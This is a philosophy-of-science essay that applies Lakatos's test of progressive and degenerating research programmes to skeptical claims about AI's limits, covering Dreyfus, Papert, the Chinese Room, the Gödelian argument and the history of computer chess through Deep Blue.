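# Do skeptical claims about AI's limits behave like a degenerating research programme?

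## What does Lakatos's test ask of a research programme?

Skepticism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that there are limits on what machines will be able to do. Since the 1960s, skeptics have named many such limits, including chess, the board game Go, ordinary language, common sense and reasoning. Machines have since passed many of them. Newer skeptical arguments hold that AI capabilities will soon plateau, meaning that their growth will slow markedly and lastingly. It is not obvious how much the earlier failures should count against these arguments. When a skeptic's prediction fails, the central claim behind it may be wrong, or only a detail may be, and the two cases look much the same at the time.

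"Skeptic" here is a neutral term for anyone who argues for a limit on AI capabilities. The disputed claims are capability claims, which are about what a machine can or cannot do, not what it understands or experiences.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) developed a well-known test for telling a healthy line of argument from a failing one. He worked it out mainly from the history of physics and chemistry, but also applied it to Marxism. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, later used it against the AI research of his day.

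### Why Lakatos judged series of theories

Lakatos began from a difficulty in the work of Karl Popper, his senior colleague in London. For Popper, people hold a theory scientifically if they can name in advance an observation that would refute it, and they should drop the theory if that observation is made. Lakatos replied in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), a radio talk that sums up his method, that "scientists have thick skins", and he thought they were mostly right not to drop a theory whenever an observation contradicts it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Astronomers also accepted Copernicus's theory long before they could confirm one of its main predictions. If the earth circles the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, but according to the Stanford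 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), nobody detected that shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published.

Every theory has failures, so Lakatos argued in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) that science would have to discard everything it has if one failed prediction were enough to reject a theory. Theories differ in how their supporters respond to failures, and that only becomes visible over several versions of a theory. He therefore proposed judging research programmes, each a series of theories that share a core of assumptions while the rest changes over time. In *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), he called it a "category mistake" to describe a single theory, taken by itself, as scientific or unscientific.

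### How blame moves from the core to the belt

The hard core of a programme consists of the assumptions its supporters keep when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. An astronomer cannot predict what will appear in the sky tonight from these laws alone. The prediction also requires assumptions about the positions and masses of the planets, the way air bends light, the behaviour of telescopes and much else. These auxiliary assumptions form the protective belt, which supporters change when a prediction fails.

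The logic of a failed prediction has the form that logicians call modus tollens. Let C stand for the hard core, B for the protective belt and O for the observation that the two together predict:

1. If C and B are both true, observers will see O.
2. Observers do not see O.
3. Therefore C and B are not both true.

The conclusion doesn't show whether C or B is false. A programme's negative heuristic is a rule, set in advance, to keep C and look for the fault in B. Its positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for changing B, so that supporters don't just use the first excuse they find. In Newton's programme, an astronomer who found a planet off course knew to look for another body pulling on it.

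Lakatos used to illustrate this in lectures with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. The Newtonian keeps his theory of gravitation and proposes a small unseen planet nearby, works out its mass and orbit, and asks for a bigger telescope. When the telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, calculates where the cloud must be, and sends a satellite. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments. In a way he never admits defeat, but every excuse commits him to a claim that other people can check. If the satellite finds the cloud, the programme has led to a discovery that nobody was looking for.

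Arguments about AI fit the same pattern. Suppose a critic holds that real thinking needs a living body, and that diagnosing illness well from written notes takes real thinking. Together these assumptions imply that no computer program will diagnose well from notes. If a program then does, the critic could give up the claim about bodies, or keep it and decide that diagnosis from notes never took real thinking. Both responses are logically consistent, so any objection to the second must rest on something other than logic.

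### Progress and degeneration

Lakatos judged a revised theory by what it predicts. He considered a series of theories, each of which alters its predecessor to deal with some failure. He called the series theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some previously unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. A programme is progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. Anyone can check for theoretical progress at once by working out what the new theory implies, but checking for empirical progress requires waiting to see whether the predictions come true, possibly for a very long time.

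*Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (Duerr and Wolf, 2023), a study of rival theories of gravity, gives two further conditions. The new theory must keep the confirmed successes of the old one, and the change must follow from the programme's own heuristic. Lakatos was also less strict about timing than his definitions suggest. Every step should add new content, but confirmation need only come "intermittently".

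Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. Before Newton, most people took comets for divine warnings, while a little-known theory of Kepler's held that they moved in straight lines and so would never return. On Newton's theory, some comets travel in closed ellipses. Edmond Halley concluded that a comet he had observed in 1682 was one of these and would return. It reappeared at the end of 1758, after both he and Newton had died. Lakatos got some details wrong, giving the interval as seventy-two years rather than about seventy-six and saying that Halley calculated the return "to the minute". Halley had predicted only the approximate year, but that was still far more than any rival theory could offer.

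Marxism was Lakatos's standard example of failure. By his account, it began with bold predictions: the working class would sink into absolute poverty, the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, socialist societies would have no revolutions of their own, and socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. All four predictions failed. Marxists then used a theory of imperialism to explain rising living standards, and they also explained the revolution in backward Russia, the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, the events in Prague in 1968, and the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. Lakatos objected to these explanations because Marxists devised them all after the event and none led to a successful prediction of anything else, not because they were false.

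The example of Soviet Marxism illustrates Lakatos's test but is weak evidence that the test works. Lakatos had been a committed Stalinist and then a prisoner of the Hungarian regime, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that he wanted a criterion that would class Soviet Marxism as unscientific.

### What makes a prediction novel

Lakatos's test requires a programme to make novel predictions, so it earns no credit for predicting what everybody already expects. But philosophers have meant several things by "novel", and the choice of meaning can change whether a programme is judged progressive or degenerating.

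In the temporal sense, a prediction is novel if nobody yet knows the fact it predicts. Einstein's theory implied that two stars would appear a different distance apart when the sun stood near them during an eclipse, and before Einstein no one had thought to look. In the comparative sense, a prediction is novel if rival theories make the fact unlikely or rule it out, as Kepler's view that comets move in straight lines ruled out a comet's return. Duerr and Wolf also mention a looser sense, in which a new interpretation of known facts is enough. That seems too generous for judging failed predictions, since almost any excuse for the failure would count as novel.

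Elie Zahar, a younger collaborator of Lakatos, added another sense of novelty to deal with the case of Mercury. The planet's orbit slowly rotates around the sun in a way that Newton's theory could not account for, and astronomers had known this for decades before Einstein explained it. On the temporal reading, Einstein's theory gets no credit for the explanation, which struck almost everyone as wrong. Zahar proposed, and Lakatos accepted, that a known fact can still count as novel if no rival predicts it and the programme's core was not designed to explain it. Einstein had built his theory to solve other problems, and its mathematics also accounted for Mercury's orbit. John Worrall, who later co-edited Lakatos's papers, went further and argued that a fact gives a theory no special support if the theorist used that fact to construct it, for instance to set an adjustable number.

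A critic who studies an AI system's mistakes and then says that systems of that type make such mistakes has only described them. If the critic instead derived the mistakes from a general argument devised without looking at them, the mistakes support the argument, even if other people had noticed them first.

In Lakatos's test, a novel prediction is about something that supporters of rival programmes and people in general did not expect. It loses its value if its author built the theory to fit the result.

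### Three kinds of ad hoc change

Critics usually call a theory "ad hoc" when someone has patched it to escape a refutation. Lakatos distinguished three ways a patch can be ad hoc, each of which breaches a condition for progress.

A change made to save a theory from contrary evidence may predict nothing new. Lakatos gave the example of a physicist who announces that "all bodies are Newtonian except for seventeen anomalous ones". The theory survives because it now covers less. Lakatos could tolerate such a list of exceptions as a stopgap, as long as people kept treating the exceptions as problems to solve.

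A patch may predict something new that is never found. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier tried to explain Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, closer to the sun. The proposal was testable, and the same reasoning had led him to Neptune in 1846, but nobody ever found Vulcan.

A patch may also predict something new and true without following from the programme's own heuristic. In 1900 Max Planck made a formula for the radiation of hot bodies work by assuming that energy comes in packets, though the physics of the time gave him no reason to think so. Duerr and Wolf cite Planck's quantum among the ad hoc hypotheses that later evidence supported. They define the term differently, calling a hypothesis ad hoc when neither the threatened theory nor background knowledge gives good reason to believe it. By that standard Vulcan does fairly well and Planck's quantum does badly.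 Calling a hypothesis ad hoc is therefore not very informative unless the critic says which fault they mean.

The seventeen exceptions and Vulcan show the faults that matter most for a run of failed predictions. Both are ad hoc rescues, meaning changes that save a claim from a failed prediction without predicting anything new that comes true.

### Feyerabend's objection and the programmes that recovered

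Lakatos allowed confirmation to come intermittently but never said how long an interval is too long, so his test never forbids continuing a programme. In 1975 his friend and opponent Paul Feyerabend asked, if a programme without results may still succeed later, "why not wait a bit longer?" (quoted in Branahl, *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, 2024).

Feyerabend raised a dilemma for Lakatos's test. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, which is the same fault Lakatos had found in Popper. If they only use the test to grade programmes and may keep working on any of them, following it is hard to tell from having no rules at all.

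Lakatos took the milder option, in which his method appraises a programme's record to date and does not advise anyone what to work on. He held that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, so long as its supporters keep the record public. Motterlini (2013) recounts that Lakatos planned a full reply to Feyerabend but died on 2 February 1974 before writing it. His surviving letters do not contain one either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the matter as still open.

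Lakatos's leniency had some basis, because programmes do recover. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of the weight of hydrogen. When chlorine was measured at 35.5, Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification methods. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, who had made careful measurements, declared the idea baseless. In the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school showed that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms that behave alike in chemical reactions but differ in weight, and that only physical methods can separate them. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a good reason to eliminate the programme, which eventually turned out to be progressive.

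A second recovery was embarrassing for Lakatos's own school. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of very large score gains between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead.

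A claim can be true even if its defenders have a poor record of prediction. Lakatos thought that science aims at truth, but his test measures only success at prediction. To connect the two, he needed an extra principle, that programmes which predict well are more likely to be near the truth, and he once urged Popper to adopt a principle of this sort. A verdict of "degenerating" describes how people have defended a claim. It is also some evidence about whether the claim is true, but only if we accept this principle, and Lakatos gives no way to determine how strong that evidence is.

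Branahl tries to close part of the gap Feyerabend identified by adding a third category, the stagnant programme, which is neither progressive nor degenerating because nobody can yet evaluate it. A programme must meet four conditions to qualify. Researchers in the field must themselves see the lack of empirical results as a problem, and no rival may be making progress. The obstacle must lie outside the theory, in limited instruments, money or human ability, rather than in bad predictions. The theoretical work must also be too valuable to drop. His cases come from fundamental physics, where a decisive experiment can be out of reach for generations. He concedes that "whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins," and so sets no limit in years on how long a programme can count as stagnant.

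Few capability claims would fit this category. A claim that no machine will do some task is usually easy to test once someone builds a candidate machine, and rivals predict the opposite about the same machines. Claims about the distant future are the most likely exceptions.

### Four questions for a capability claim

Lakatos designed his test for theories with equations, and most claims about AI's limits are less precise. The test still provides four questions that anyone can ask about a text with a known date and the events that followed it.

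1. What did the claim forbid, and by when? A claim that machines will "never" do something can fail, but no date arrives on which it has come true. A deadline removes the difficulty that Feyerabend exploited, because the claim's author has then said how long to wait.

2. Did it follow from the hard core? If the critic who thinks that thinking needs a body also guesses that a certain product will flop, the guess tests the critic's feel for the market. Neither its success nor its failure bears much on bodies.

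3. Did rivals expect otherwise? That a machine will still be unable to do something next year is often what everyone believes. Such a prediction becomes novel when optimists have publicly forecast the opposite for the same date.

4. After a failure, did the revised claim forbid anything new? The critic who decides that diagnosis from notes never required real thinking has so far forbidden nothing. If the critic adds that examining a patient by hand does require it, and that no robot will do this as well as a doctor before a stated year, the revision has new content. It becomes an ad hoc rescue only if the robot arrives on time.

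## Is skepticism about AI one research programme or several?

It makes sense to ask whether a failed prediction followed from a hard core only if somebody held such a core and kept holding it. Suppose a chess master says in 1970 that no machine will beat a grandmaster, a translator says in 1985 that none will translate a novel, and a newspaper columnist says in 2015 that none will write a good joke. All three predictions may turn out to be false. But the translator was not revising the chess master's theory, and may never have heard of it. Such a list is some evidence that people underestimate machines, but it cannot degenerate in Lakatos's sense, because nobody was defending a hard core or altering a protective belt.

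The complaint that AI skeptics move the goalposts holds only if the people making the new claims also made the old ones, or follow those who did. People who make this complaint tend to overlook that condition. *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, a blog essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, describes "a rising class of AI critics" who rebuild their sandcastle further up the beach whenever the tide takes it. But these critics may share only a conclusion, which people can reach from premises that contradict each other.

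AI's critics have disagreed about which approaches are limited. Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that symbolic AI, which programs intelligence as explicit facts and rules, would fail. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many simple connections, as a more plausible approach. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that neural networks need help from other techniques to reach general intelligence, and he defended the use of symbols in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, published in Nautilus. Neither man retreated from his position, but pooling their claims can make it look as if skeptics first called symbols hopeless and then said networks needed them. If neural networks succeed without other techniques, that will undermine Marcus's argument but not Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI.

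In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus quotes a writer who calls AI skepticism a "nascent intellectual movement". It may be one, but a movement can contain several research programmes. A core vague enough for every member to accept, such as "human minds have something that today's machines lack", would yield no predictions until someone specified what is missing.

### Papert's three theses, and a fourth kind of claim

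A single skeptic can also make several claims at once. Seymour Papert, a mathematician working on AI at MIT, raised this against Dreyfus in a draft memo. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, separated three theses that he thought Dreyfus ran together:

- There is a limit, somewhere, to what machines can do in principle.
- Progress in AI has stalled.
- The limit is near, not far beyond what machines can already do.

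Papert worked in the field Dreyfus was attacking, and his memo is too hostile to be a good guide to what Dreyfus meant. The sorting is still useful because each thesis needs its own evidence.

Arguments that AI is limited in principle are usually very general. One is that people can respond to indefinitely many situations, while a computer has only finitely many states. Papert replied that such a limit has no bearing on research until someone says where it lies. Some limits on computers, such as being unable to draw a round square, also apply to people.

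In response to the claim that progress in AI had stalled, Papert asked how anyone was measuring progress and how much of it would refute the claim. He also thought outsiders mistake a maturing field for a stalled one, because specialists in a maturing field stop building whole machines and work on technical problems, as aircraft engineers had done. This argument has some merit, but people in a field that had stalled could use it as an excuse.

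The near limit matters most to anyone forecasting AI. Papert saw that Dreyfus inferred it largely from the stall in early AI research. That inference leaves out the size of the computers. Even if early programs failed because the tasks were beyond their machines, a machine with a million times the capacity might manage them. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

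Papert's list needs a fourth entry, the bare timeline forecast, which gives a date or a distance in time but no reason. The editor's note to Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, from about 2006, puts human-level AI "off in the distant future". Taken alone, that is a bare forecast, though Kassan's article goes on to give reasons. Surveys of experts give more exact dates. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same experts give even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116. The two events sound almost identical, so the 69-year gap suggests that the respondents did not derive their dates from a theory. A bare forecast is useful for scoring forecasters, but its failure does not count against the hard core of any research programme.

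### Five families

At least five groups of skeptics have a core definite enough to examine. Dreyfus's is the oldest. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people recombine the parts of their thoughts, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Marcus continues their argument. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, and illustrated this with an imagined octopus eavesdropping on an undersea cable. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, and built a series of tests around the idea. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress how slowly new technology spreads.

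| Family | Hard core | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied know-how (Dreyfus) | Everyday understanding is a skill of beings with bodies and needs, and facts and rules cannot capture it | General intelligence in a program made of facts and rules |
| Symbolic structure (Fodor and Pylyshyn, Marcus) | Thinking combines symbols according to rules | Reliable general reasoning in a neural network with no machinery for symbols |
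| Meaning beyond text (Bender and Koller) | Meaning ties words to things and intentions outside language | Learning meaning from text alone |
| Skill is not intelligence (Chollet) | Intelligence is efficiency in learning, and enough data or practice can produce skill without it | Strong results on truly unfamiliar problems from a system that has only practised skill |
| Slow adoption (Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor) | Institutions, safety demands and infrastructure set the pace of change | An economy transformed within a few years of an invention |

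Dreyfus's work comes closest to a textbook programme. He called it "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that symbolic AI would fail, which fairly describes a fixed core with a changing belt. But what he ruled out changed. In the 1960s, in passages that Papert quotes, he denied that digital computers as such could behave intelligently, while accepting that the brain is an information-processing device of another sort. By 1992 his target was programs built from facts and rules, and he held that a computer simulating a neural network is not running such a program. An intelligent neural network on a digital computer would therefore contradict his earlier claim but not his later one. Whether he kept to one programme depends on which claim was the core. Branahl notes that abandoning the core means abandoning the programme, so a critic who swaps cores after a failure has started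 a new programme, though the old failures still count as evidence about that critic's judgement.

The symbolic family mixes two questions that the psychologist Steven Pinker separates: whether people think the way neural networks do, and whether bigger networks are the way to build better AI. Fodor and Pylyshyn were mostly concerned with the first. They also allowed that a network might carry out symbol processing underneath, so if a network reasons well, their followers can say it must have learned to handle symbols. That reply is an ad hoc rescue unless someone predicts beforehand what researchers will find inside the network and the prediction proves correct. Marcus's engineering claim is easier to refute.

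The slow-adoption family of claims is barely about capability. Even if machines could pass every test, hospitals and courts might still take decades to change how they work. Slow adoption also wouldn't show that capabilities had stopped growing.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the rulebook to match the characters by shape and copy out a reply. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running a program also handles symbols by their form alone, so Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding.

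Critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle thought this would only give the man more symbols to process. Philosophers still disagree about these replies.

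The dispute hardly matters for a record of predictions, because Searle assumes perfect performance from the outset. His story describes a machine that speaks flawless Chinese, so no capability result can refute him, and a machine's mistakes don't support him either. His argument has had no failed predictions to explain away, so the charge of degeneration does not apply to it. The same is true of the view, which Rapaport (2026) reports in *Has AI Succeeded?*, that language models pass the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation) but are still not intelligent.

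Some skeptics need more than the Chinese Room to support a forecast about AI. Belshaw, in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, links the argument to the later description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which remix patterns in text without understanding. To infer a limit on behaviour from this, a skeptic has to add that a machine's lack of understanding will eventually show in what it does. That is a claim about capability, and Searle's argument doesn't support it. Papert had noticed this shift between questions twelve years before Searle wrote. He warned that discussions of whether a mechanical chess champion was feasible kept turning into discussions of its "inner experience".

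### The Gödelian argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for a precise limit on what machines can do. He started from a theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of starting assumptions and rules for deriving formulas from them. The logician Kurt Gödel proved the theorem in 1931. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent system S that contains simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to build a formula, G(S), that amounts to the statement "this formula is unprovable in S". If S proved G(S), a contradiction would follow, so S cannot prove G(S), and G(S) is therefore true.

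Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to the mind:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so its output corresponds to the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(S) as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(S) is true.
4. Therefore that machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

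An engineer can add G(S) to the machine's assumptions, but this makes a new machine with its own Gödel formula. A machine that keeps adding such formulas without end still follows a finite rule, so Lucas applied the theorem again to the enlarged system.

The standard reply concerns step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G(S) is true, and a machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can. To conclude that G(S) is true, the person must also know that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes which people correct, and that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out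 that people could have to assume their consistency and still be wrong. Lucas conceded that naive set theory, which seemed to be common sense, turned out to be inconsistent.

Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that the system describing a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to write down its Gödel formula. On his view, the argument shows that either no formal system captures human arithmetic, or one does and people cannot comprehend it. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert, so Lucas seems to be in the same position as the machine.

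The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave it a new form in 1994. In the 1994 version, suppose a system F captures all my reasoning, and I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Let F′ be F plus the statement that I am F. I can then see that F′ is sound and that its Gödel formula is true. But F′ cannot prove that formula, although by assumption F′ captures what I can see. Critics attack the claim that I know my reasoning is sound. Drew McDermott pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, whose error went unnoticed until 1890. Penrose distinguished such correctable slips from truths that mathematicians find unassailable, but McDermott found the distinction too vague. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. According to Koellner, he never argued that his theorems show the mind cannot be mechanised. He concluded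 that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

Even if Lucas's argument is correct, it rules out very little. He allowed that machines could simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour and could outdo people at most of arithmetic. He denied only that one machine could do everything a mind can. AI-written proofs, however hard, do not contradict him, because he did not claim that any particular theorem was beyond machines. He also said in advance that a device that answered its own Gödel question correctly would not be a machine "within the meaning of the act", so no machine could count against him. The part of his case that is open to doubt is its requirement that people be able to see the truth of the Gödel formula of any consistent machine they are shown.

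Penrose went further and inferred that mathematical understanding is not computation at all, and that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. A follower might conclude that machines will never match human mathematicians at research, and AI-written proofs would count against that prediction. But the prediction follows only if computation cannot reach the same theorems by another route, and nothing in Gödel's work supports that assumption.

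### Earlier uses of Lakatos in arguments about AI

Dreyfus called symbolic AI "a paradigm case" of a degenerating programme. It was a proper unit to judge in this way because its researchers shared the assumption that people produce intelligence by using facts and rules, and they kept that assumption while revising their programs. His definition of degeneration was looser than Lakatos's because it covered momentum and popularity but not whether the revisions predicted anything new. He described an approach that begins with impressive results, meets problems that resist it, stagnates, and loses its followers once a better alternative appears.

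In 2012 the computer scientist Kevin Korb gave a lecture subtitled "AI as a degenerating scientific research program". IEET's notice of the lecture, *A History of AI* (2013), presents AI as a whole discipline whose goal is to produce an artificial intelligence. But a shared goal is not enough to make a research programme. Symbolic and neural-network researchers both had that goal, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus described them as two opposed visions, each with its own research programme.

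*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) draws the boundaries more carefully. The programme's core is the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain, and its belt contains particular designs, training data and learning rules. Tiny changes to an image can fool these networks but not people. Doerig and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models lack some mechanism, and as guidance for building better ones. They judge the programme "highly progressive", though many of them work in it. Their verdict is about explaining brains, and a network could be a bad model of the brain and still outperform people.

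The closest attempt to answer this question is a 2026 blog essay by gus1365199. *Summits and Goalposts* argues that critics may fairly raise the bar after a machine clears it if the new bar comes from a positive theory and commits them to new predictions. By that standard, the essay counts Chollet's successive tests as something like a progressive programme. Treating these tests as a single programme is reasonable, since the same people keep revising an instrument built on one theory. However, a new test that current models fail proves less than the essay suggests, because its designers can pick tasks they already know to be hard. The test becomes a risky prediction only when they also say which future systems will fail it, and until when. The essay contrasts Chollet with "many commentators" who invent excuses, but it names none of them. Showing that their skepticism is degenerating would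 require choosing one commentator and tracing what that person predicted after each failure.

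## How did the predictions about chess and Go fail?

Board games make it easy to trace what a critic predicted and what the critic said once the prediction failed, because matches have dated results and ratings show roughly how strong a program is. Chess also mattered to both sides. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat a program that Simon had helped to write, in 35 moves. Dreyfus (1965) replied to Simon's forecast in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

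### Why Dreyfus separated chess from checkers

Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already beaten a former Connecticut champion, so Dreyfus needed to explain why chess should be different. He argued that in checkers, captures are forced and pieces block one another, so a machine can "count out" the possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Chess has too many possible moves for that. A human player first notices that part of the board looks promising or dangerous, which Dreyfus called zeroing in, and only then starts counting. He thought that zeroing in depends on cues from all over the board that the player is barely aware of, and that faster counting could not replace it.

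Dreyfus built this contrast into a general classification. He grouped checkers with simple logic, as activities with exact rules that a machine can work through. He put chess and Go in a class of "complex-formal" activities, which have equally exact rules but too many possibilities to enumerate. He expected progress in the first class, but thought significant developments in the second would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", perhaps something like a brain. He concluded that intelligent activities do not lie on a continuum and that, for programmers, "the boundary is near".

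Papert used arithmetic to dispute this. A checkers player has about seven legal moves in an average position, and a chess player has about thirty. Looking twenty moves ahead in checkers means considering 7²⁰ sequences, or about 80 quadrillion, which would take about 2,500 years at a million sequences a second. So Samuel's checkers program could not have been searching every possibility either. It looked a limited distance ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were, and chess programs did the same with less success. Dreyfus may have been thinking only of long runs of forced moves, but chess has those too.

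Dreyfus had a partial answer. He admitted that the two games differ in degree and argued only that exponential growth makes this a difference in kind in practice. This is reasonable, but it makes the boundary depend on computer speed, for which he gave no figures. Papert also thought Dreyfus had skipped some dull explanations for the weakness of chess programs. They had played so few games that they were probably full of programming errors, and no programmer as gifted as Samuel had worked on chess for as long as he had worked on checkers.

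### Mac Hack and Papert's dilemma

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, soon wrote a better chess program called Mac Hack. It picked out the plausible moves in a position and looked ahead only along those. Greenblatt could also make it consider every legal move for the first few steps, so that it avoided the short traps that catch novices. In its first tournament, in January 1967, it scored half a point from five games and received a provisional rating of 1239, according to a report reproduced by Chess for All Ages (2017). The report calls it a beginner. It had found a couple of pretty combinations but was very weak in the endgame.

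Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost in 37 moves. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with only Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess as comment. Dreyfus objected that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

He was right about that sentence, which comes from a survey of the programs of the day. He was not right about the work as a whole. He had put chess in the class where significant developments needed a new kind of computer, and Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital one. So a good deal depended on whether Mac Hack was a significant development, and Papert argued that either answer would hurt Dreyfus:

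- If Dreyfus says no, because the program is not world champion and does not think like a person, then his limit lies above ordinary human play. Researchers who hope only to match ordinary people are not deluded, and the boundary is not "near" in any sense that should worry them.
- If he says yes, he was wrong about chess. He can keep his general theory, but the method that misled him about chess is the same one he used to place the boundary everywhere else.

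The "no" answer was more defensible in 1968 than Papert allowed. He called Mac Hack's play "creditably good tournament chess", which is generous for a program that had started out with a beginner's rating. Dreyfus could also have escaped the dilemma by predicting a specific limit, for instance that no digital computer would play at master strength. Other people could have tested that prediction, and it would have proved false in 1983, when a machine called Belle earned the title of master in the United States.

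Dreyfus came closer to a testable claim in the early 1970s. By then he granted that Mac Hack was reasonably competent, but he thought it had stopped improving because of the limits of digital computers. Chess programs on digital computers kept improving for decades. This counts against his theory of chess more than the lost game does, because he had derived the claim from the theory.

Another prediction Dreyfus drew from it turned out better. If people are good at zeroing in and machines at counting, then a player who could call on a machine should be "a formidable opponent". In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, organised a match between players assisted by computers, and for some years such teams were stronger than programs playing alone. The prediction was not very novel, though, since Dreyfus himself cited three other researchers who had proposed that people and computers work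 together.

### Hofstadter's speculation and Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. Asked for a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He called this speculation and warned that his opinions might change.

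The speculation allowed for a machine that could become chess champion, but not for one that could do nothing else. IBM's Deep Blue was such a machine. In February 1996 it won the first game of its first match against Kasparov, giving up a pawn for no visible immediate return. Kasparov, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and recalled thinking that a computer would never make it. Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would get the pawn back. Kasparov went on to win the match.

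For the rematch in May 1997, the IBM team built hardware that could analyse 200 million positions a second (Lake, 1997) and gave the program more chess knowledge and a better way of evaluating positions. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* records that most experts still expected Kasparov to take at least four of the six points. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had told his students the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. Kasparov lost by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*, it was the first match Kasparov had ever lost.

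Deep Blue was an extremely narrow program. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, pointed out that it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had made a similar point after the first match. One example in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* is whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. Any beginner can answer that question, but Deep Blue could not, even though it could produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

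The result refuted both the link Hofstadter had drawn between chess and general intelligence and Dreyfus's view that strong chess needs a human way of taking in the board. Simon was wrong about this too. In 1996 he told a reporter that he had expected computers to catch up with people by being selective, as grandmasters are, and not by brute force (in a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*). So Simon, the best-known optimist, and Dreyfus, the best-known critic, had both thought that champion chess would have to resemble human chess in some important way. They disagreed about whether a computer could manage it.

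Several other claims survived Deep Blue. It gave no reason to doubt that human players zero in on parts of the board, and it did not show that fast search is enough for general intelligence. If anything, it made chess a worse milestone toward general intelligence, which was a loss for optimists who had treated it as one. Hofstadter's later reaction was that Deep Blue played very good chess, "so what?" In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he explains that we learn nothing from it about how people understand a chessboard. That fits what he had wanted from AI since early on, an account of human thought, but it does not make the 1979 speculation about what a chess program would have to be like correct.

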